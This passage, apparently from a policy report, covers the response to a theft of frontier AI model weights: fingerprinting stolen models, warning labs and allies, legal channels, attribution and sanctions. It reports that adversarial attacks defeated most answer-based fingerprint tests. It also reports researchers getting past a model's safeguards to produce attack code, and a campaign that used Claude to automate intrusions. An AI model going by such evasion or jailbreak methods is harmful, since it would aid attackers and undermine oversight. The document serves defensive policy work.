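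A thief can defeat this first test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second one that matches up the units before comparing them, though it doesn't give an exact probability. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, avoid the problem by measuring how much each layer changes the text passing through it. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents the text, the main measure is

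$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length of the list as a vector, which stays the same when someone reorders it. Using 200 secret test texts, they correctly sorted all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The models had at most 14 billion weights, so the results may not carry over fully to a frontier model. Investigators would also need access to the suspect model's internal calculations.

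Knowing which version the thief took would help. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and could detect when two with the same base had later been trained differently. A developer that had saved several versions might use such a method to find the one closest to the stolen model.

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, investigators have to judge it by its answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which the original reliably gives an unusual wrong answer, and checks whether the suspect gives the same one. This method identified 87.8 per cent of related pairs of models while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. If investigators tested 200 services and one ran the stolen model, they should expect about two false alarms. A match would then be correct only about 30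 per cent of the time, which makes it useful as a lead but weak as proof.

*Stemma* also assumes that the service isn't trying to evade the test. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten other fingerprinting methods that rely on a model's answers, and defeated eight of them on every fingerprint question. If a state runs the stolen model in secret, investigators won't be able to query it.

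The comparison can wait because a saved copy doesn't deteriorate and the methods are still improving. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) reported similarity scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated families. When Tang and colleagues retested the method that October on a different set of models, unrelated pairs averaged 0.751, and the method correctly cleared only 28.6 per cent of them. Keeping the whole model would let an investigator run a newer test instead of relying on an AttnDiff fingerprint, which would be weak evidence.

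## Warning other laboratories, likely targets and allies

Investigators can wait months to compare a suspect model with the stolen one, but the addresses and access records they save on the first day may help others that afternoon. The thief may already be inside a second laboratory, preparing to use the model against a hospital, or storing the files on a server in another country. The people who could act in each case need different facts, and most won't learn of the theft unless the developer or the government tells them.

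### Other laboratories

In December 2009 Google detected an intrusion from China that had taken some of its intellectual property. Google found that the same campaign had targeted at least twenty other large companies, and it was still notifying them when it announced the attack on January 12, 2010. A group that has spent months preparing to steal from one AI developer would have good reason to try the same method on others.

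If the intruder came in over the network, the warning should list indicators of compromise, the technical traces that others can search for. These include the addresses that received the data, the hashes of the intruder's programs and the names of any accounts the intruder created. Another laboratory's security team can search a month of traffic logs for a few addresses in about an hour, and a match is reason enough to disconnect the machine. If the intruder is copying two terabytes from that laboratory at 100 megabits per second, another 45 gigabytes leaves with each hour of delay. After the transfer has finished, the search can only confirm a second theft.

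Indicators such as server addresses become much less useful once the intruder knows that others are looking for them, because new servers and altered programs won't match. Working habits are harder to change, so a description of how the intruder gets in, such as by stealing login tokens from engineers' home computers, may be useful for months. The developer should therefore pass on the addresses in its first call and describe the method once it has worked it out, perhaps two days later.

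A flaw in a supplier's product can expose every laboratory that uses it. In December 2020 the security company FireEye was investigating a theft of its own tools when it found that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. It published the details on December 13, five days after disclosing its own breach, and CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the software that night. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The US government later estimated that the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. After a weight theft, a similar warning should name the product and version and suggest a way to block the attack. The supplier should get the warning at the same time, because it has to write the fix.

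Warning others about a recruited insider is more delicate, because naming a suspected employee to a competitor could ruin an innocent person's career. The first message can instead describe how the recruiter made contact, such as through a consulting offer from a particular front company. Other laboratories can then ask their staff whether anyone has had the same offer. If there is a named suspect, the FBI can check whether that person has worked elsewhere in the industry.

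### The channels in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the channel closest to what a developer needs after a theft. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* gives potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators as examples of what they may share. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, including to detect threats and prepare their incident response.

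The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have used this channel to exchange security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. But routine exchanges between safety teams are poor evidence of what would happen after a theft in the middle of a weekend night. The agreement is voluntary, so a developer whose weights are stolen could tell nobody. The six members don't include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, France's Mistral, or smaller companies such as Fireworks that may hold other firms' weights. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies and was exploring how to share with governments.

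A government can give laboratories intelligence that they don't have. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that American intelligence agencies should look for foreign states' efforts to target AI developers and quickly share what they find with the industry through both classified and unclassified channels. The unclassified channel is essential in the first hours because the engineer searching the logs may have no security clearance. An agency can usually send a list of addresses without explaining how it obtained them.

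CISA has long sent such alerts, but its role in AI security is uncertain. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work with AI firms and infrastructure operators. CISA had no visible part in it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). The following month CISA's acting chief sent senior leaders a memo that included partnerships among the agency's new priorities, as Geller reported in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (2026). A developer that has just lost its weights shouldn't have to work out which office is in charge. The FBI is probably the best first call, because it would be involved in freezing the relay server anyway and can bring in CISA.

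The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse was created to deal with software flaws, and the order behind it does not mention warnings about stolen models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse with the National Security Agency and CISA. Its job was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those that participants found, and help distribute the fixes in order of priority. The White House (2026) launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, says companies should still report active incidents through the existing channels.

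Gold Eagle coordinates software repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them. When it launched, the administration hadn't specified who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some use in setting priorities for repairs. After a weight theft, Gold Eagle could help software maintainers decide what to fix first, but it wouldn't help another laboratory find the intruder.

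### Liability and antitrust

In the United States, companies that share warnings rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law lets the federal government collect and distribute threat information, and lets companies share it voluntarily with the government and each other. Companies that follow its rules get protection from lawsuits and some protection from antitrust and regulatory action. The law's definition of a threat indicator covers a description of the information an intruder took.

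When a developer reports to the federal government, its protection from lawsuits depends largely on using the Department of Homeland Security's system. A developer that phones the FBI should therefore also send the same indicators through that system, but it shouldn't delay the call to do so.

The law has also lapsed twice. It expired on September 30, 2025, came back on November 12, and lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). On February 3 the president signed a renewal retroactive to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). That renewal ran to the end of September, and another extended the protections to December 11. As of early December 2026 they are still in force, but they will expire within days unless Congress acts.

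Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035, and are trying to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The standoff had already lasted more than a year when Starks (2026) wrote *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

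It isn't clear how much a lapse would slow a warning. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) reports a security executive's account that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse, until they were sure the protections had returned. But Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* reports that the security chief of the hospitals' information-sharing centre said the lapse had almost no effect on its members. Both accounts may be accurate. The hospitals had been sharing for years, whereas the AI laboratories' agreement dates only from 2025, and their lawyers may be more nervous. Retroactive renewal helps with a later lawsuit but doesn't reassure a lawyer who has to approve a message during a lapse.

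Antitrust lawyers worry about exchanges between competitors because a court may treat them as evidence of collusion. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since the information is technical, unlike prices or business plans. The 2015 law went further and exempted such sharing for cybersecurity purposes. Both clearly cover sending five competitors a list of an intruder's addresses. But an agreement among the laboratories to delay their next models while they check their networks could raise antitrust concerns, even if it's sensible, because they compete partly on release dates.

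Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under both antitrust and export control law. Until they have it, laboratories can agree in advance on a standard message form, with fields for addresses, times and techniques but not for commercial plans. Their lawyers can approve the form once, so a security team can fill it in at night without asking them again.

The robbed company may worry more about its reputation. If it warns other laboratories first, its competitors learn of the theft before its customers or investors do, and if its shares trade publicly, those competitors may then hold inside information. The Forum or a government agency could reduce this problem by sending the warning without naming the victim. The other laboratories can search their own logs without knowing whose weights were stolen, although some may guess.

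### Likely targets

A stolen copy runs without the developer's safeguards, so the next victims may have nothing to do with AI. A water company, for example, can't work out what to do from a notice that someone has stolen an advanced model. It needs to know which attacks have become more likely and how much harder they will be to stop.

A warning about a stolen model should compare it with models that anyone can already use. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it find software flaws and write attack code. The US government responded with export controls on the model. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) says that Anthropic reproduced the results with less capable models, and that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. The government withdrew the controls almost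 20 days later, after Anthropic made several commitments, including one to report malicious activity. A warning that a stolen model can write attack code could cause a similar overreaction if it doesn't mention that free models can do the same.

The government may already have test results for the stolen model. Executive Order 14409 called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and for a voluntary scheme that would give officials access for up to 30 days before a developer released a model to other trusted partners. Spencer Fane found no publicly confirmed framework by the August 1 deadline. Even a working scheme might not cover a model the developer uses only internally. The order's tests also don't measure biological capabilities, so the developer's own testers may have to write that part of the warning. They should prepare a one-page description of each model's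 most dangerous abilities before any theft, and update it when the model changes.

Software maintainers are in the best position to act on such a description if the model is good at finding flaws. The model's developer may have already used it to search important software and have a list of unfixed flaws, many of which the thief's copy could probably find again. Without mentioning the theft, the developer can ask each maintainer to treat the flaws in its own software as urgent. A simple repair may take an afternoon, but users can take weeks to install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw is. For the most serious flaws, maintainers should help the largest operators install the fix before publishing it.

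Infrastructure operators can install pending updates, disconnect control equipment that doesn't need to be on the internet and assign someone to watch logins overnight. A large electricity company could do much of this within hours. Meserole expects the greatest effects on small, poorly funded operators in water, energy, health care and local government, which skilled attackers used to consider not worth the effort. Such an operator may depend on one part-time contractor. Government would do more good by warning the companies that maintain systems for hundreds of small operators and asking them for one or two specific changes.

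DNA synthesis firms make genetic material to order, and many check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. They need a warning only if tests show that the stolen model gives real help with making a pathogen or toxin. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft discovered that AI tools could redesign the genes for known toxins so that screening software often missed them. They confidentially told the people who could fix the software, worked with them on a repair for about ten months and published the finding in October 2025. Nobody could rewrite screening software in the first hours after a theft, but a firm could send doubtful orders to a human reviewer, recheck recent orders and ask unfamiliar customers for proof of their work. An order usually takes days to make and ship, so a hold that begins a day late can still stop it, although a determined buyer may find a firm that doesn't screen.

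Warnings to likely targets and allies can generally wait a little longer than warnings to other laboratories. A well-equipped state might have the stolen model running within a day or two, but a criminal group would probably need longer. If the first report is vague, the sender can spend several hours finding out which model is missing. The sender can't wait that long if somebody is already using the model, or if the thief has published the weights and thousands of people are downloading them.

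### Allies

Dutch police can deal with a relay server in Amsterdam more easily than American investigators can. The Dutch police can call the host in its own language, and the host may already know them. The warning to the Dutch should give the server's address, the times of the connections in a stated time zone and the hashes of the stolen files. It should also request a specific action, such as quietly suspending the server before anyone contacts the customer.

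Suspects may also be travelling. A flight from San Francisco to London takes about ten and a half hours. If investigators identify an employee who left with a drive that morning, British officers may have time to meet the plane, but a warning sent the next day would come too late for that. The British government may also want to warn laboratories in its own country, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The French government would be a natural choice to warn Mistral, which isn't in the Frontier Model Forum.

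Intelligence partnerships are the quickest way to send anything secret. The closest is the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), whose agencies already have secure connections and staff who know one another. But the country that supplies a secret normally controls who else may see it, so a British agency couldn't read an American report to a laboratory in London without permission. The American agency should send a second version that the British can pass on. The Netherlands, France, Germany and Japan aren't in the group, so the US would have to use its separate arrangements with each.

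The network of AI safety institutes is better at explaining what a stolen model can do than at finding it. The US convened its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with members including the UK, Japan, Singapore and the EU. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes compare methods of testing models and have no power to seize a server. But an institute that tested the stolen model before its release could tell its own government the same day whether the danger lies mainly in cyberattacks or in biology. Arnold and Llerena describe Britain's AISI as a potential source of trusted expertise for American policymakers too.

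A regulator may have useful information that it isn't allowed to share. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows but doesn't require the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in other countries, provided they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. Arnold and Llerena want the US and its close allies to build a system for such exchanges, because the Commission's AI Office will receive information that could help protect Americans. But the provision refers to regulatory authorities, and the US has no general federal regulator for AI. The FBI is a police and intelligence agency, so an agreement would have to settle which American office could receive a report and whether it could pass the report to investigators.

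Officials can't negotiate all that in an afternoon. If no arrangement exists, the developer can tell the AI Office and the American authorities itself, since the confidentiality rules for officials don't stop it from sharing its own information. There are similar obstacles within the US. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what states can do with information from companies' assessments of their internal models, even when federal officials would benefit from it.

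### Contact with the suspected state

In September 2026 the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. If the first evidence pointed to Chinese hackers a few hours after a theft, American officials would have to decide whether to use the channel before they knew if the evidence was right.

One reason to contact China early is that it may misread what the US does next. American agencies might be disconnecting servers in several countries, putting military networks on alert and preparing an operation against a machine in China. Chinese officers who saw only these steps could take them for the start of a cyberattack and respond in kind. The US might also be wrong to suspect the Chinese government. If a criminal group in China has the weights, only Chinese police can search its premises. The Chinese government would have its own reason to want the weights found, because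 a model without safeguards could be used to attack Chinese hospitals too.

But if the Chinese government ordered the theft, a detailed message would help it. A list of addresses would show which machines the investigators had found and, by omission, which they had missed. Chinese intelligence could then move the files and look for the source of the American information. The government could also deny everything without consequence. A channel is also useful only if China answers, and China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

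Most of this disagreement is about what to put in the message. To prevent a misreading, the US has to explain its actions but need not disclose its evidence. It can say that it is responding to a theft, that its measures are defensive and limited, and whom to call with questions. It can leave out the addresses, the method and any accusation, and wait to name a culprit publicly until investigators know more.

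Even a short message to China confirms that someone has noticed the theft, so the US should send one early only if it is about to do something that China could see and misunderstand. An operation on a machine in China would probably justify an early message, but asking a hosting company in Ohio to suspend a customer wouldn't. Asking for China's help with a particular server is riskier, because the request has to identify the server. It makes sense if investigators have no other way to reach the machine and good reason to suspect criminals rather than the state. If American intelligence is secretly watching that server, the request could do more harm than good.

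### Secrecy and false alarms

Anyone warned about a theft could alert the thief, even by accident. Suppose each organisation warned has a 2 per cent chance, an invented figure, of leaking the warning to the thief that day, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 98 per cent with 200. This is why a developer might call five laboratories while investigators are still trying to freeze a relay server, but wait before alerting 200 utilities.

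The first warning to another laboratory should go by telephone to someone the caller knows, because the intruder may be reading that laboratory's email too.

Secrecy also becomes less valuable quite soon. A thief watching the transfer will see it stop when the developer cuts the connection, and will see the relay server go offline when the host suspends it. After that, investigators can still hide what they know, but not that they are looking, so secrecy is a poor reason to keep another laboratory from checking its logs.

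A false alarm is usually cheap for a laboratory. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the reported theft is real. If it is, there is a 10 per cent chance that the same intruder is in a particular second laboratory, and in that case a 25 per cent chance that a warning prevents another theft. If that theft would cost $100 million, the warning is worth

$$0.30 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 \times \$100\ \text{million} = \$750{,}000$$

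to that laboratory. Ten engineers who spend two eight-hour days checking logs, at $200 an hour each, cost $32,000. With these invented figures, a warning would be worth sending even if the reported theft had only a 2 per cent chance of being real.

That calculation treats each warning as if it were the first. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed warnings let harm build up unseen. False alarms also cost some recipients far more than $32,000. A hospital that disconnects important equipment may have to postpone treatment, and a synthesis firm may delay a legitimate laboratory's work. A suspicion strong enough to justify calling another AI developer may therefore be too weak to justify telling a hospital to disconnect equipment.

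Limited, graded notices take account of these differences. Security teams already mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. Red is for the named recipients only. Amber allows them to tell people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. Green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear allows publication. A government could use the same labels after a weight theft:

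| Label | Recipients | Content | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Named security contacts at other laboratories and in affected allied states | Addresses, times and the suspected way in | On reasonable belief that a theft is under way or has happened |
| Amber | Maintainers of exposed software, large infrastructure operators, synthesis firms if relevant | What to fix or watch for, with few details of the theft | After the attempt to freeze the copy, and within a day |
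| Green | Smaller operators and the firms that maintain their systems | The model's relevant abilities and one or two protective steps | Once the developer knows which model is missing |
| Clear | The public | Confirmed facts and advice | When secrecy no longer helps, or at once if the thief publishes the weights |

Each notice should say how confident the sender is and when to expect an update. If the alarm turns out to be false, the sender should tell everyone who received it, so that a hospital doesn't keep its equipment offline for a week needlessly. The delay before the amber notice also needs a fixed time limit, because investigators will always have a reason to ask for one more day and the people at risk won't be there to object.

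Graded notices favour large companies with known contacts, and a small laboratory might be warned only after the thief has robbed it too. The Frontier Model Forum's plan to include other frontier companies would help a little. Governments could also keep a list of every developer and host that holds frontier weights, with a 24-hour telephone number for each.

All of this works much better if the people involved agree on it beforehand. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain health emergencies within a fixed time, and to the standard scale that nuclear authorities use to classify incidents. For AI, he proposes a registry where laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to particular scenarios, and an authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. In the plans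 for a weight theft, it might find that four laboratories expect CISA to warn the others, while CISA expects the Forum to do it. Companies may resist putting such commitments in writing because they prefer to stay free to decide later, but a list of whom to call would commit them to very little.

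## Attribution, sanctions and prosecution

A government can't punish anyone for the theft until it establishes who carried it out and on whose behalf. This process, called attribution, usually takes weeks or months. Another laboratory can search its logs for the intruder's address without knowing who the intruder is.

### From a server to a culprit

If a trace ends at a rented server in Amsterdam, the records may show which account controlled it but not who was using that account. Even if investigators find that person, they still have to work out whether he was acting for an intelligence service, for a company that hoped to sell to one, or for himself. The server can be suspended before any of this is known, but prosecutors need a name to charge the thief, and a government accusing another state needs evidence that it ordered the theft or knowingly took the files.

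Attribution usually starts with technical traces. In November 2014 hackers erased data at the film studio Sony Pictures and published its private emails. The erasing program resembled known North Korean malware, according to the FBI's *Update on Sony Investigation*. CRN's *Sony Breach Linked To North Korean Attackers, FBI Says* reported that the hackers had also used infrastructure seen in earlier North Korean attacks. Many security researchers were unconvinced, because hackers can copy each other's code and hijack each other's servers. The FBI replied that it was withholding some evidence to protect its sources. A month later the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain why officials were much surer than outsiders.

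Motive also helped attribute the Sony hack to North Korea, because the studio was about to release a comedy about killing the country's leader and few other governments had reason to object. Motive will help less after a weight theft, because nearly every capable state and many companies would like a frontier model.

How much a clue is worth depends on how often it would turn up if somebody else were guilty:

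$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{clue})}{P(\text{not guilty}\mid\text{clue})} = \frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{not guilty})}\times\frac{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{guilty})}{P(\text{clue}\mid\text{not guilty})}$$

Suppose investigators think a certain group is as likely to be guilty as not (the figures here are invented). They find a piece of code that the group leaves in 60 per cent of its intrusions and other hackers leave in 5 per cent of theirs. The odds that the group is guilty rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent. But if other hackers have started copying the code on purpose, and it turns up in 30 per cent of their intrusions, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. A second clue of the same kind wouldn't help much, because anyone who planted the first probably planted the second too.

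Confidence in an attribution grows over weeks mainly because new kinds of evidence arrive, and much less because analysts spend longer on the same log. For example, investigators get the server's payment records through a court order, the thief uses the same machine against another victim, or an intelligence agency overhears two officials discussing the files. Such evidence is harder to fake than a few lines of code.

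### Intervals in five cases

The intervals below run from the attack or, for SolarWinds and the 2025 espionage campaign, from its discovery or disclosure.

| Case | Start | Public attribution | Sanctions or charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014 (25 days) | Sanctions on January 2, 2015 (39 days); charges made public on September 6, 2018 (nearly 4 years) |
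| WannaCry, a worm that locked computers around the world | May 12, 2017 | December 18, 2017, by the US (220 days) | Both on September 6, 2018 (482 days) |
| SolarWinds | December 13, 2020 | January 5, 2021, as "likely" Russian (23 days); April 15, 2021, naming Russia's foreign intelligence service (123 days) | Sanctions on April 15, 2021 (123 days) |
| Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange | February 21, 2025 | February 26, 2025 (5 days) | None publicly known for this theft |
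| Espionage campaign run with Anthropic's Claude | Mid-September 2025 | November 13, 2025, by Anthropic (about 2 months) | None publicly known |

Krebs on Security (2014) confirms the date of the Sony attribution. The attribution was fast partly because Sony had called the FBI within hours. Sanctions followed quickly because the US did not have to identify the individual culprits to impose them. It sanctioned three North Korean organisations and ten officials without claiming that all of them had taken part. The US did not charge a programmer until 2018.

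Attributing the Bybit theft took only five days. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says North Korea Hacked Bybit as Details of $1.5B Heist Emerge* reports that the thieves took about $1.5 billion and that the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor, which it had been following since 2022. Anyone could also track the stolen cryptocurrency on a public ledger, but no such ledger exists for stolen weights. A government could still name the thief within a week if it had already been watching the group responsible for years before the theft.

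An early clue about who carried out an attack can be right and still need months of checking. Three days after WannaCry began to spread, a Google researcher pointed out that an early version shared code with North Korean malware. The US took seven months to accuse North Korea publicly. With SolarWinds, it gave a provisional attribution after three weeks and imposed sanctions later. That seems a good model for a weight theft, because the public learns what officials believe before anyone has to act on it.

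The 2025 case is different because a company made the attribution. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for using Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of a campaign against around 30 organisations. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was as successful or autonomous as reported. Anthropic said it had banned accounts and notified victims during the first ten days, long before it publicly named anyone. A laboratory that loses its weights can do the same, but its opinion about the culprit shouldn't be enough to justify sanctions, because it has an interest in blaming a powerful state rather than a careless contractor.

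### Mistaken and planted evidence

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the US was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. In the investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, FBI agents searched the homes of two California teenagers about three weeks after the first alarms. An Israeli teenager had coached the pair.

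The US didn't retaliate against Iraq over the intrusions, so the suspicion did no lasting harm. But the early evidence was reasonably persuasive, because the timing, the motive and the foreign address all fitted Iraq, and nobody had planted any of it. A theft of weights during a crisis over Taiwan would look Chinese for much the same reasons.

Attackers planted false evidence when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Their malware knocked out the event's website and Wi-Fi during the opening ceremony on February 9, and part of it closely resembled a North Korean tool. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky examined the malware's Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a program, listing the tools used to build it. The header matched one from a North Korean program, but the tools it listed were too old to have produced the rest of the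 malware. The attackers had evidently copied the header to mislead investigators.

American intelligence wasn't fooled for long. The Washington Post reported on February 24 that US officials blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, and in October 2020 the US charged six of the agency's officers over this and other attacks. Anyone who relied on code alone in the first few days might well have accused North Korea. Shared code had been one of the stated grounds for attribution in the Sony case.

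### Sanctions for stolen models

The US already has several kinds of sanctions that could apply to weight theft, and they require much less proof than a criminal trial.

Executive Order 13694, issued in 2015 and amended since, lets the Treasury freeze the American property of people who steal trade secrets through computer intrusions. It also covers companies that knowingly use such secrets for commercial gain, so it could apply to a firm that runs stolen weights but did not steal them. The order fits less well if an employee carries the weights out of the building on a drive.

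The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) covers significant theft of American trade secrets by any method. The president must impose at least five sanctions from a list on any foreign entity identified in the latest periodic report. Because the sanctions have to wait for a report, the Act is a poor tool for the first week after a theft.

The government was also slow to use the law, which the president signed in January 2023. The first sanctions under it came on February 24, 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). They targeted Operation Zero, a Russian broker of hacking tools that had bought exploits stolen between 2022 and 2025 by Peter Williams, an employee of an American defence contractor, as the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates*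 (2026) reports. The Treasury also sanctioned the broker under Executive Order 13694 that day, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, so the government can use the law and the order against the same target.

The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send it American goods such as AI chips. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) explains that a listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. This low threshold makes a quick listing tempting, but a mistaken one may last because a committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote and must be unanimous to remove it.

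Listed companies find ways around the restriction. Just Security cites evidence that some Chinese technology firms set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule to cover subsidiaries but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 and still released GLM-5.3 nineteen months later, though it might have done better with unrestricted access to chips.

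The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, it would order an assessment of attacks on American closed models, create a public list of attackers, and authorise Entity List placement and sanctions against them. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 on April 22, a week after its introduction. In July it still had not moved beyond the committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

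Despite its title, the bill is mostly about distillation. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) argues that the bill's definition of model extraction is too broad and relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Such breaches are a natural test for customers who query a model excessively, but suit weight theft poorly. Existing law on trade secrets and computer intrusion fits weight theft better.

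European sanctions have been slower. The EU has had a sanctions programme for cyberattacks since 2019, but every member state has to agree to each listing. Its first listings came in July 2020 and covered several attacks, including WannaCry, which had spread more than three years earlier.

### The response to distillation

No government has yet had to respond publicly to the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest recent precedent is the American response to distillation, which copies a model's abilities but not its weights.

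As early as 2024, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax. Google also described similar attempts on Gemini that month.

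The White House responded on April 23 with a memo to the heads of federal agencies. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of industrial-scale campaigns to steal AI secrets and said the administration would share intelligence about their methods with American AI companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026).

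The government took six to seven months to formally accuse companies that American developers had already named. Some of that delay did little harm, since no accusation could have recovered 16 million answers. The urgent work was blocking accounts, and the developers were doing that themselves. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Intelligence about those networks would have been useful in February, so that part of the April memo came late.

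Politics also affects the timing. Axios noted that the memo could complicate President Trump's planned trip to Beijing the following month. A weight theft would create similar conflicts, and officials might delay an accusation for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

A proposal in Just Security would impose penalties in stages. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. The president would then create a dedicated sanctions programme with intermediate measures, such as a ban on American cloud providers renting them chips for training, and would freeze the three Chinese companies' property only if they carried on. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it. The reasoning is that a government that imposes its harshest penalty at once has nothing left to threaten and invites retaliation. China could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, for which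 the US has few substitutes.

Threats meant to stop distillation would need some changes to work against weight theft. A distiller has to keep querying the model, so a threat can persuade it to stop, but a thief who has copied the weights has no need to come back. The government could still threaten the thief over using the model, selling it or stealing the next one. The legal basis would be firmer than for distillation. Just Security calls it a novel question whether a model's extracted answers count as trade secrets, but a secret weight file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce almost certainly qualifies as one.

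### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is the best guide to how an American prosecution might go. He took trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the early dates in the case.

| Date | Event | Time from Google's discovery |
|---|---|---|
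| December 8, 2023 | Ding signs a statement that he has deleted all Google's files | 21 days before |
| December 14, 2023 | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7 | 15 days before |
| December 29, 2023 | Google discovers his earlier uploads, cuts off his access and locks his laptop | 0 |
| January 6, 2024 | The FBI searches his home and seizes his devices | 8 days |
| March 6, 2024 | The FBI arrests him | 68 days |
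| January 29, 2026 | A jury convicts him on all 14 counts | 25 months |
| August 20, 2026 | The judge acquits him on the seven espionage counts | Nearly 32 months |
| September 1, 2026 | The judge sentences him for theft of trade secrets | 32 months |
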